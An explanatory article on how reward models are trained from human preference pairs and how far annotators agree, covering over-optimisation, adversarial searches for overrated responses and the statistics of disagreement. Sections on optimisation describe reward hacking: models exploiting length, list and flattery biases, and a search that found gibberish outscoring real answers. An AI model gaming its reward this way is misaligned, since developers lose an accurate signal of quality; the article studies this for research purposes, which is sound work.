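# Annotator disagreement and what it means for an AI response to be truly low quality

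## What does it mean to say that a reward model overrates a response?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how highly people would rate the response. Developers train it on human judgments, then use it in place of human judges, who are too slow and expensive to read everything a language model writes during training. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use reward models to choose the best of several drafts and to filter data.

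A reward model overrates a response when it gives the response a higher score than it deserves. For some tasks, what a response deserves is clear, because a sum has a correct answer and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Much of what people ask of a chatbot can't be checked this way. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, and illustrates this with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. One reader will like the rhymes in the first poem, and another will like the castle in the second.

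### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which response an annotator judged better. An annotator is anyone who makes these judgments, whether a crowdworker, a trained contractor or an expert.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia built a public collection of about 40,000 such pairs. The researchers took prompts that real users had typed into chatbots and had two different language models answer each one. Three to five annotators then independently compared the two answers on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The scale had no midpoint, but annotators could declare that neither response was valid. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and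 regions took part.

Wang and colleagues removed much of the disagreement from their data before training the reward model. For each pair, they kept the three judgments that were closest together and discarded the rest as outliers. If those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. They then averaged and rounded the remaining judgments for each pair, and excluded pairs that came out at zero from training.

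Labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, ranked four to nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Some interfaces allow ties, while others force a choice. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

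To build the reward model itself, developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which would normally pick the next word, with one that outputs a single number, r. They then fit r to the pairs with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose that r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator would choose A about 73% of the time. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all pairs. A label for A widens the gap between the two scores, and a label for B narrows it.

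The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, so a score means nothing on its own. A reward model can therefore overrate a response only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

A large gap between the scores of responses A and B means the reward model predicts that nearly everyone would choose A, but A may be only slightly better. If seven of ten annotators choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.85, because sigmoid(0.85) is 0.70. If all ten choose A, training pushes the gap as wide as it will go, even if each annotator only slightly prefers A.

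The formula also treats a split among annotators as chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took a large reward model's scores as correct and drew labels at random with the probabilities that Bradley–Terry assigns. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% favored the lower-scored response. If annotators behave this way, some will be expected to prefer the lower-scored response, and one person who does is little evidence that the score is wrong.

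### How optimisation finds the errors

A reward model may predict annotators' choices reasonably well on responses like those in its training data, but problems arise when someone searches for the responses it scores highest. The simplest way to search is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning does something similar more gradually, by changing the language model itself.

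Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a toy case to show why searching for high-scoring responses leads to overrating. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then a response that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. The other 2 points are error, which the search selects for along with quality.

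Selection of this kind shrinks the gain but cannot reverse it. The gain can reverse only if a feature that correlated with quality in the training data stops doing so. Length is the standard example. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but a reward model can learn to reward the length instead of the information. Searching for high-scoring answers then leads to ones so long that the extra words add nothing. Gao and colleagues report seeing this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

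The training data do contain such openings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training collection. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time. They also built pairs that differed mainly in one feature (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asked people and reward models to choose. On average, the feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) brings together earlier studies with a similar result for length. Longer responses are somewhat over-represented among the chosen ones, and RLHF greatly amplifies the skew.

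*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a clear example of a response that scores well for bad reasons. A wordy solution with several steps of mathematical reasoning scored at the 99.8th percentile of all responses scored, but its final answer is wrong and it does not follow the required format.

Measuring the effect over a whole course of optimisation is harder, since it would take fresh human judgments at every stage. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they used to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised responses against the small models while recording the scores from both the large and small models. The large model in such an experiment is called the gold reward model. Its scores are defined as correct, so the other model's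 errors can be measured.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score went on climbing. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected responses have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted it to data with n up to 1,000 and then checked it with n up to 60,000. The stretch beyond the peak, where raising the reward model's score lowers the true one, is over-optimisation.

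More preference data delays the peak, but the effect grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and found that the best attainable gold score grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. That term rises only from about 2.5 at 600 comparisons to 3.6 at 300,000, the largest number they used.

These experiments give "overrated" an exact meaning by stipulation. In the main set-up of both, the gold reward model always labels the response with the higher gold score as the better one, so its labels never conflict, and there is no second gold model that scores responses differently. Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and what people actually want as another source of over-optimisation, which their set-up leaves out. For instance, an annotator may choose a response that only appears to do what was asked.

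### Finding a response and showing that it is bad

Researchers also search for overrated responses on purpose, to expose and repair a reward model's weaknesses before a language model in training learns to exploit them. Such an adversarial search has two steps: finding responses that the reward model scores highly, and showing that these responses are bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the test for a pair of responses as two inequalities:

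r(A) > r(B), while r_gold(A) < r_gold(B).

Anyone who can run the reward model can check the left-hand inequality in seconds, but the right-hand one depends on a gold reward that nobody has outside a synthetic experiment. Bukharin and colleagues intend the gold reward to capture "the reward induced by human values" and approximate it with human judges or other language models. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) makes a similar division. It defines a failure as a response that is unambiguously preferred or unambiguously not preferred, and whose score contradicts that status.

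A candidate exploit is a response that a reward model scores highly but that someone suspects is bad. It becomes a confirmed exploit once someone shows that it is low quality, using a stated standard and a stated test.

Sometimes the second step takes no effort. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find meaningless text that would score well with a reward model then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. The gibberish averaged +43.78, against +17.48 for answers that GPT-5 had written to the same prompts, and all 800 pieces outscored the corresponding GPT-5 answer. For a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the winning text consisted of repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. Random strings of tokens scored about −3, so the reward model gives high scores to the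 particular nonsense that the search found, not to nonsense in general. Anyone can see without a panel of judges that the winning text is not a story, and it is hard to imagine a standard of quality by which it would be better than one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use a question about the health benefits of regular exercise as an illustration. One answer names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a single sentence, and another gives the same benefits as a numbered list. Suppose the second answer also has headings, bold type and a paragraph of explanation under each item, and every statement in it is true. If a reward model scores it far above the single sentence, is that evidence of an exploit?

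By one standard, the answer is yes. *BiasReducer* (2026) tells a language model to judge "substance only" when it rates responses. Under this rule, greater length, bullet points and headers must not raise the rating by themselves, and a short plain answer that fully meets the request deserves as high a rating as a long formatted one that adds nothing. If the explanations under the items add nothing, the gap in scores is therefore an error. But the rule is a decision about what should count, and it doesn't settle whether the explanations add something. Two readers are likely to disagree about that.

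If majority preference is the standard, a reward model that favours lists may well not be overrating them, because people like lists too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave people pairs of responses that differed mainly in list structure, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three annotators in only about 15% of cases, the lowest figure for any of the five features. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of cases, so majority preference can show that a reward model overrates some of these features but not others. It is also unclear whether a reward model that favours longer responses overrates them by this standard. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that people often favour more detailed answers and leaves open whether their preferences are independent of length.

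A researcher also cannot assume that the longer response is the overrated one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, pairing each incorrect answer with a concise correct answer and with a wordy correct one. An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to counter that bias, showed the opposite bias and lost accuracy when the correct answer was wordy. Both tendencies could be called errors because the problems had right answers. The exercise question has no such right answer when every statement in both responses is true.

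Adversarial searches run into this difficulty in practice. As a comparison for their own method, Bukharin and colleagues deliberately over-trained a language model against a reward model and examined its responses. Many were good, with minor quirks such as "excessive formatting", and they judged them not necessarily worse than the responses from before the training. The responses were candidate exploits because optimisation had driven up their scores, but many of them failed at the second step.

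So the second step needs a standard of quality. Where no calculation or test can supply one, the usual standard is human judgment, and people often disagree about which of two responses is better. Wang and colleagues could drop the pairs their annotators disagreed about most and train on the rest. Someone deciding whether a long, tidy, accurate answer is an exploit cannot drop the disputed cases, because that answer may be one of them.

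## How often do people disagree about which response is better?

In most of the datasets below, two people who compare the same pair of responses agree on which is better 60% to 80% of the time. If they chose at random, they would agree 50% of the time. Each dataset's rate depends on who the annotators were, which pairs they saw and which answers they could give.

### How researchers measure agreement

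The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. Whether a rate is good depends on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, labelers chose among four texts, and the researchers' choices matched theirs 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Both rates are above the 25% expected by chance with four options, though they would be below chance with two.

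Kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, the original version, compares two annotators and calculates p_e from how often each of them uses each label. Preference pairs usually have two nearly balanced labels, because it is arbitrary which response appears first. In that case p_e is 0.5, and an agreement rate of 71.4% gives a kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428.

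When most labels fall into one category, kappa can be low even if annotators usually agree. Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 responses is acceptable, and they agree on 90. If each accepts half of the responses, p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each accepts 90 of them, p_e rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44. The agreement rate alone can also mislead, since two annotators who each accept 90% of responses at random will agree 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Both problems can arise when annotators judge single responses as good or bad, because most responses in an ordinary batch may be good and most of those from an adversarial search may be bad. *Assigning factuality values to semantic relations* reports a case from biomedical text in which 88% of the items fell into one category. Its annotators scored 0.91 on a measure of overlap that does not correct for chance, but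 their kappa was 0.75.

Several other statistics extend the same idea:

- Fleiss' kappa covers more than two annotators. It pools everyone's labels to estimate chance agreement, so one careless annotator can lower the figure without being visible in it.
- Weighted kappa treats near misses as milder than opposite answers. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between two labels. On a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", two strong and opposite preferences cost 16 units and two slight and opposite ones cost 4. The result mixes how often people disagree with how far apart they are.
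- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with several kinds of scale. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between labels, so two alphas may not be comparable.
- The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses, and not from differences between annotators or from random error. It falls when the responses are similar in quality, even if the annotators judge as well as before.

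An ICC can also describe either a single rating or an average of several. If single ratings have an ICC of 0.40, the average of five has an ICC of 0.77. Someone who sees only the higher figure may think that individual annotators agree much more than they do.

There is no accepted threshold for good agreement. *Building an annotated corpus for automatic metadata extraction* sets out a common scale on which a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Assessing the difficulty of annotating medical data in crowdworking* cites an alpha of 0.667 as "the lowest conceivable limit". Kappa and alpha are nearly equal for a large set of two-way choices, so a score of 0.428 would be moderate on the kappa scale but well below the 0.667 limit.

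The handling of ties can change agreement figures more than any choice of statistic. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of responses. On 60 pairs both have a preference, and they agree on 51 of those. On the other 40 neither has a preference. Their measured agreement can range from 51% to 91% without any change in their opinions. If they must choose, they will agree on about 20 of the 40 by luck, for a total of 71%. If they can declare ties and the researcher drops the tied pairs, agreement is 51 out of 60, or 85%. If ties count as a label, agreement is 91% when both annotators use it and 51% when only one does.

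How often people disagree also depends on how the question is asked. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each category of painting. The experts both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the rankings matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

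### What the figures are

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gave one of the earliest detailed accounts of annotator disagreement in training a language model. OpenAI hired people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained them, discussed hard cases with them and dismissed the weakest. In the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one set of comparisons that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The two rates involving researchers exclude cases where either person was indifferent, which probably raised them.

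Difficulty had a large effect on agreement. Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. In the hardest pairs, both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, labelers agreed with each other on 70.8% of pairs from a model trained only on examples, but on 60.4% of pairs from a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. The second figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the drop is only suggestive. If the drop is real, it matters for exploits, because optimisation produces the responses that labelers disagree about.

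The researchers agreed on about 95% of the cases they had discussed with each other. Discussion may have corrected oversights, but it also meant their judgments were no longer independent.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group agreed 77.3% of the time, although OpenAI had not given them the screening test that the first group passed. Bai and colleagues (2022) found lower agreement in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. They had let crowdworkers apply their own ideas of helpfulness and had not selected them for agreement. The test covered about 320 comparisons, from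 a dataset that already excluded ties and the weakest preferences. Because the 63% figure compares crowdworkers with researchers, the closest match in the summarisation work is the 77% figure, not the 72% one.

Later benchmarks fall in the same range. *RMB* (2024), a test for reward models, had students compare responses and found 70% agreement on helpfulness but 86% on harmlessness. *HREF* (2024) used 16 graduates, with four annotators per pair. Each graduate had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly in a qualifying test, but on ordinary pairs, agreement between each annotator and the others averaged only 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

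Nobody can calculate disagreement rates for much of the data that developers train on. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that major public preference datasets either have one annotator per pair or give only a combined label. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. One of them, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. Annotators could declare a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268. In 39% of pairs, annotators preferred opposite responses, and at least one had a strong preference.

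HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of responses. Three to five annotators per pair scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, rather than choosing between the two directly. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a strong one. Weighted kappa was 0.389, and preferences diverged in 24% of pairs. These figures include pairs that the original public release had dropped because annotators disagreed so much.

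Annotators strongly opposed each other more often in HelpSteer2 than in MultiPref, even though HelpSteer2 looks like the less divided dataset. In 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it, compared with 11% of MultiPref pairs. The share of diverging pairs also tends to grow with the number of annotators, since each additional person might disagree with the rest.

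*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied long reports that AI systems write after searching the web. For each of 5,651 questions, three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, chose the better of two reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed 57.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.412 to 0.444. Kappa was higher for questions about law (0.503) and science (0.476) than for those about daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

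These experts' kappa of 0.428 isn't directly comparable with the 0.268 for MultiPref's annotators, so it doesn't show that the experts agree more. The experts had two options, while MultiPref's annotators had five and its kappa penalised strong disagreements more heavily. The pairs also differed. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious faults and kept the two best for each question, so their experts never had the easy task of choosing between a good report and a bad one.

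### Two worlds with the same agreement rate

An agreement rate is an average over many pairs, so very different sets of pairs can have the same rate. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) raises a version of this problem, noting that annotators may either agree or disagree on the cases that matter most.

Take the rate of 71.4%. For any pair, let p be the share of people who would choose response A. Two randomly chosen people agree if both choose A or both choose B, which has probability

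p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

If every pair of responses divided people in the same proportions, agreement of 71.4% would mean that each pair split them about 83 to 17. With p as the majority's share, that level of agreement requires p(1 − p) = 0.143, which gives p ≈ 0.83.

Now suppose people are unanimous on some pairs and choose by coin flip on the rest. If u is the share of unanimous pairs, two people agree with probability u + (1 − u)/2. Setting this to 0.714 gives u = 0.428, so people would be unanimous on about 43% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 57%.

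Adding a third annotator doesn't help to tell these worlds apart. Three people are unanimous with probability

p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p).

This expression depends on p only through p(1 − p), just as the agreement rate does. The share of unanimous votes must therefore be 1 − 1.5 × (1 − 0.714), or about 57%, whatever the mixture of pairs. Lv and colleagues report 57.8%, which is close to this prediction and fits both worlds. Three votes on two options can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so nothing else in the data could distinguish the two.

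With four annotators, the probability that they all agree is 1 − 4p(1 − p) + 2[p(1 − p)]². The squared term makes this probability differ between the scenarios, but only slightly. With ten annotators, the difference is clear.

| Result of the vote | Uniform world: every pair splits 83 to 17 | Mixed world: 43% unanimous, 57% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 71% | 71% |
| Three annotators are unanimous | 57% | 57% |
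| Four annotators are unanimous | 47% | 50% |
| Ten annotators are unanimous | 15% | 43% |
| Ten annotators split 5–5 | 2% | 14% |

The difference matters when judging a single response. Suppose three annotators compare a candidate exploit with an ordinary response, and two of them prefer the ordinary one. In the uniform world, there is an 83% chance that most people prefer the ordinary response, if both responses were equally likely beforehand to be the more popular one. Asking more people would make the majority preference clearer. In the mixed world, a 2–1 vote can only come from a pair on which people are evenly divided, so it is no evidence that the candidate is worse, and no number of further votes would produce a stable majority.

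Even a 3–0 vote against the candidate is less reliable in the mixed world than in the uniform one. In the uniform world, it matches the majority view more than 99% of the time. In the mixed world, a quarter of unanimous votes come from annotators who were each equally likely to pick either response and agreed by chance.

Real data probably lie somewhere between these extremes. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two pairs from the summarisation data, one that split annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. If every pair split people 83 to 17, about one in 2,800 pairs with 22 votes would split evenly. But these two pairs were picked as illustrations, so they can't show how common each kind is. The gap between law and the arts doesn't settle the question either. If labels were balanced within each topic, the gap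 could mean splits of 85 to 15 in law and 80 to 20 in the arts, or unanimity on 50% of law pairs and 35% of arts pairs.

An 83 to 17 split between two responses may mean that 17% of people consistently prefer the less popular one, or that everyone picks it 17% of the time through inattention or indecision. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking the same people again later. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a review of language processing research, found that researchers very rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves.

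### Is human agreement a ceiling for reward models?

Many researchers treat the human agreement rate as the highest accuracy a model could reach. This was the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, and *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls human agreement on images a "practical human reference ceiling". Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels. The natural reasoning is that a model can hardly match people more often than they match each other. The InstructGPT figures seem to fit, since reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

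But a model can have an advantage over a person that the argument leaves out. It can learn to predict the majority's choice every time, whereas an annotator reports a personal preference, even when it is a minority view. In the uniform world, where every pair splits 83 to 17, such a model would match a randomly chosen annotator 83% of the time, while two annotators match only 71% of the time. In the mixed world, it would match the annotator on all the unanimous pairs and half of the evenly split ones, which comes to 71%.

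If m is the majority's lead on each pair of responses (0.66 for an 83–17 split), the agreement rate is (1 + the average of m²)/2. The ceiling, meaning the best possible accuracy against one annotator, is (1 + the average of m)/2. Since m lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least as large as the average of m², so the ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate. For 71.4% agreement, the ceiling is between 71% and 83%. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reached the same general conclusion through simulations.

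Experiments with reward models suggest that the rate at which labelers agree with each other is not the limit on how well their choices can be predicted. On one set of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time, while their larger reward model agreed with a labeler 70.8% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, but the combined vote of at least three labelers matched another labeler 74.4% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels.

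When a reward model and one annotator disagree about an ordinary pair of responses, the annotator is not necessarily closer to the majority view. The annotator is more likely to be closer when the disagreement is about a candidate exploit, because the search that produced it tends to select responses that the reward model misjudges.

Accuracy against a majority label also differs from agreement between individuals, since combining votes removes some of the individual variation. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compared an LLM judge (a language model that scores outputs in place of a person) with four people who labelled 168 images. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person, but 0.729 against their majority, which was higher than the kappa between any two of the people. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found a similar pattern for 900 chatbot responses with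 about five ratings each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between an LLM judge and the average human score, and 0.320 between one person and the average of the others.

Annotators also tend to agree more with a majority label than with each other, partly because their own votes helped decide it. When three annotators assigned diagnosis codes to medical records, one scored 74 and 66 out of 100 for agreement with the other two, and 84 for agreement with the majority. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* notes that a fourth annotator, with no vote in the label, would make a fairer comparison.

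Lv and colleagues compare their model with a human ceiling that measures something different. Their best model chose the majority's report 65.7% of the time, while the ceiling of 71.4% is the rate at which two individual experts agree. They conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limits. This is plausible in the mixed world, where even a perfect predictor would match the majority of three experts only 71% of the time, about 6 points above their model. In the uniform world, a perfect predictor would reach 92%, about 26 points above their model. Three votes per pair can't show which world is closer to the truth, but ten votes on each of a hundred randomly chosen pairs would give much stronger evidence.

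## Why do people disagree, and which disagreements are mistakes?

Suppose two of three annotators prefer an ordinary response over a candidate exploit. The third may have missed a false statement in the candidate, may like longer answers, or might choose differently tomorrow. The vote is 2–1 in every case, but only missing the false statement is clearly a mistake. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at the responses and the annotators as well as the votes.

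### Ten causes of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They randomly drew 100 pairs from each dataset in which annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one annotator had a strong preference. They used these pairs to develop a list of ten causes in four classes.

| Class | Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
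|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | When to use lists and headings, and how | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
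| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate output and other errors | Whether a response has an error, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162% because one pair can have several causes. For example, one pair of responses is about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word answer that it depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate verbosity, but the longer response is also a numbered list, so an annotator who dislikes lists might reject it regardless of its length.

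The row for errors covers errors in the responses, not errors by annotators. If one annotator misses a false claim that another notices, the first has made a mistake. But both may notice the claim and disagree about how much it matters. The list has no row for annotators who misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Xu and colleagues count these as annotation errors rather than legitimate variation between people, and acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

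Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error. Xu and colleagues infer from the same finding that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of cases. Both conclusions go further than the evidence. A researcher who sees a long response next to a short one can always point to length as a reason to disagree, but that doesn't show that length was the annotators' reason, or that they read both responses carefully.

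Even the researchers who developed the list agreed only moderately on how to apply it. Three of them separately assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62.

The percentages are also rough. With 100 pairs, a share of 24% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap between the two datasets on errors could be due to chance. The gap on refusals is too large to be chance, but probably arises because MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection on harmlessness, which tend to get refusals.

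### Does every label express a preference?

Zhang and colleagues mostly treat labels as expressions of what annotators prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, question that assumption. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times and found that, for many people and many issues, the answers were almost unrelated. These people seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

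Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response an annotator can give. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' replies from 1 to 100.

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no real preference. The test is to ask the same question again later. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. The test is to change the wording but not the meaning, and see whether the answer changes. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind.
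- A **measurement artifact** comes from the task itself, for example when an annotator is confused about the scale or doesn't read the response. The test is to include items with an obvious answer. One annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
- A **genuine preference** passes these tests. It stays stable over time and across wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts what the person actually chooses.

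To see how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings in PRISM where the same person had scored replies to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores were at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 34 points. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, reply and chatbot were all the same. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

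The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% figure isn't the share of all labels that are non-attitudes. All 44 had failed the same test, a repeated question, and the researchers sorted them into kinds by judging the content, not by test results. One consideration was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. As support, they cite that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes. But this pattern partly results from their method, because content type was one of the features they used to classify the cases.

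Some of the swings may also arise simply because PRISM annotators rated up to four replies at a time. Someone might score a greeting lower when a better one appears beside it.

For the wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. It measures opinions about requests, not preferences between responses. Across 14 pairs of similar prompts, 91% of annotators scored the two prompts in at least one pair 15 or more points apart. But similar prompts can deserve different scores, and when the researchers examined seven of the pairs closely, they judged that only three meant the same thing.

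On those three pairs, 16.7% of the 281 comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points. The rate was 24.2% for the pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 22.2% for the pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 5.0% for the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One annotator gave the reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. But these prompts may not be quite equivalent. In the first, the user asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms". In the second, the user asks for a plan to maximise power output with automatic shutdown suppressed. The first sounds more like sabotage, and its average score was 15 points higher. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, so the 16.7% depends on that person's judgment.

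Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, because the analysis excluded annotators who failed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so developers can't easily use those traits to screen out inconsistent annotators.

Removing the inconsistent annotators afterwards changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent annotators rated prompts as about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that unstable labels make the data too permissive. But someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may select strict annotators as well as reliable ones.

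### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions can also show how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people. Suppose that person i chooses response A with probability q_i, and that p is the average of these probabilities. Two different people agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). One person who answers twice gives the same answer with probability 1 − 2q_i(1 − q_i). Averaged over everyone,

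self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × Var(q),

where Var(q) is the variance of q_i, a measure of how much people's tendencies differ.

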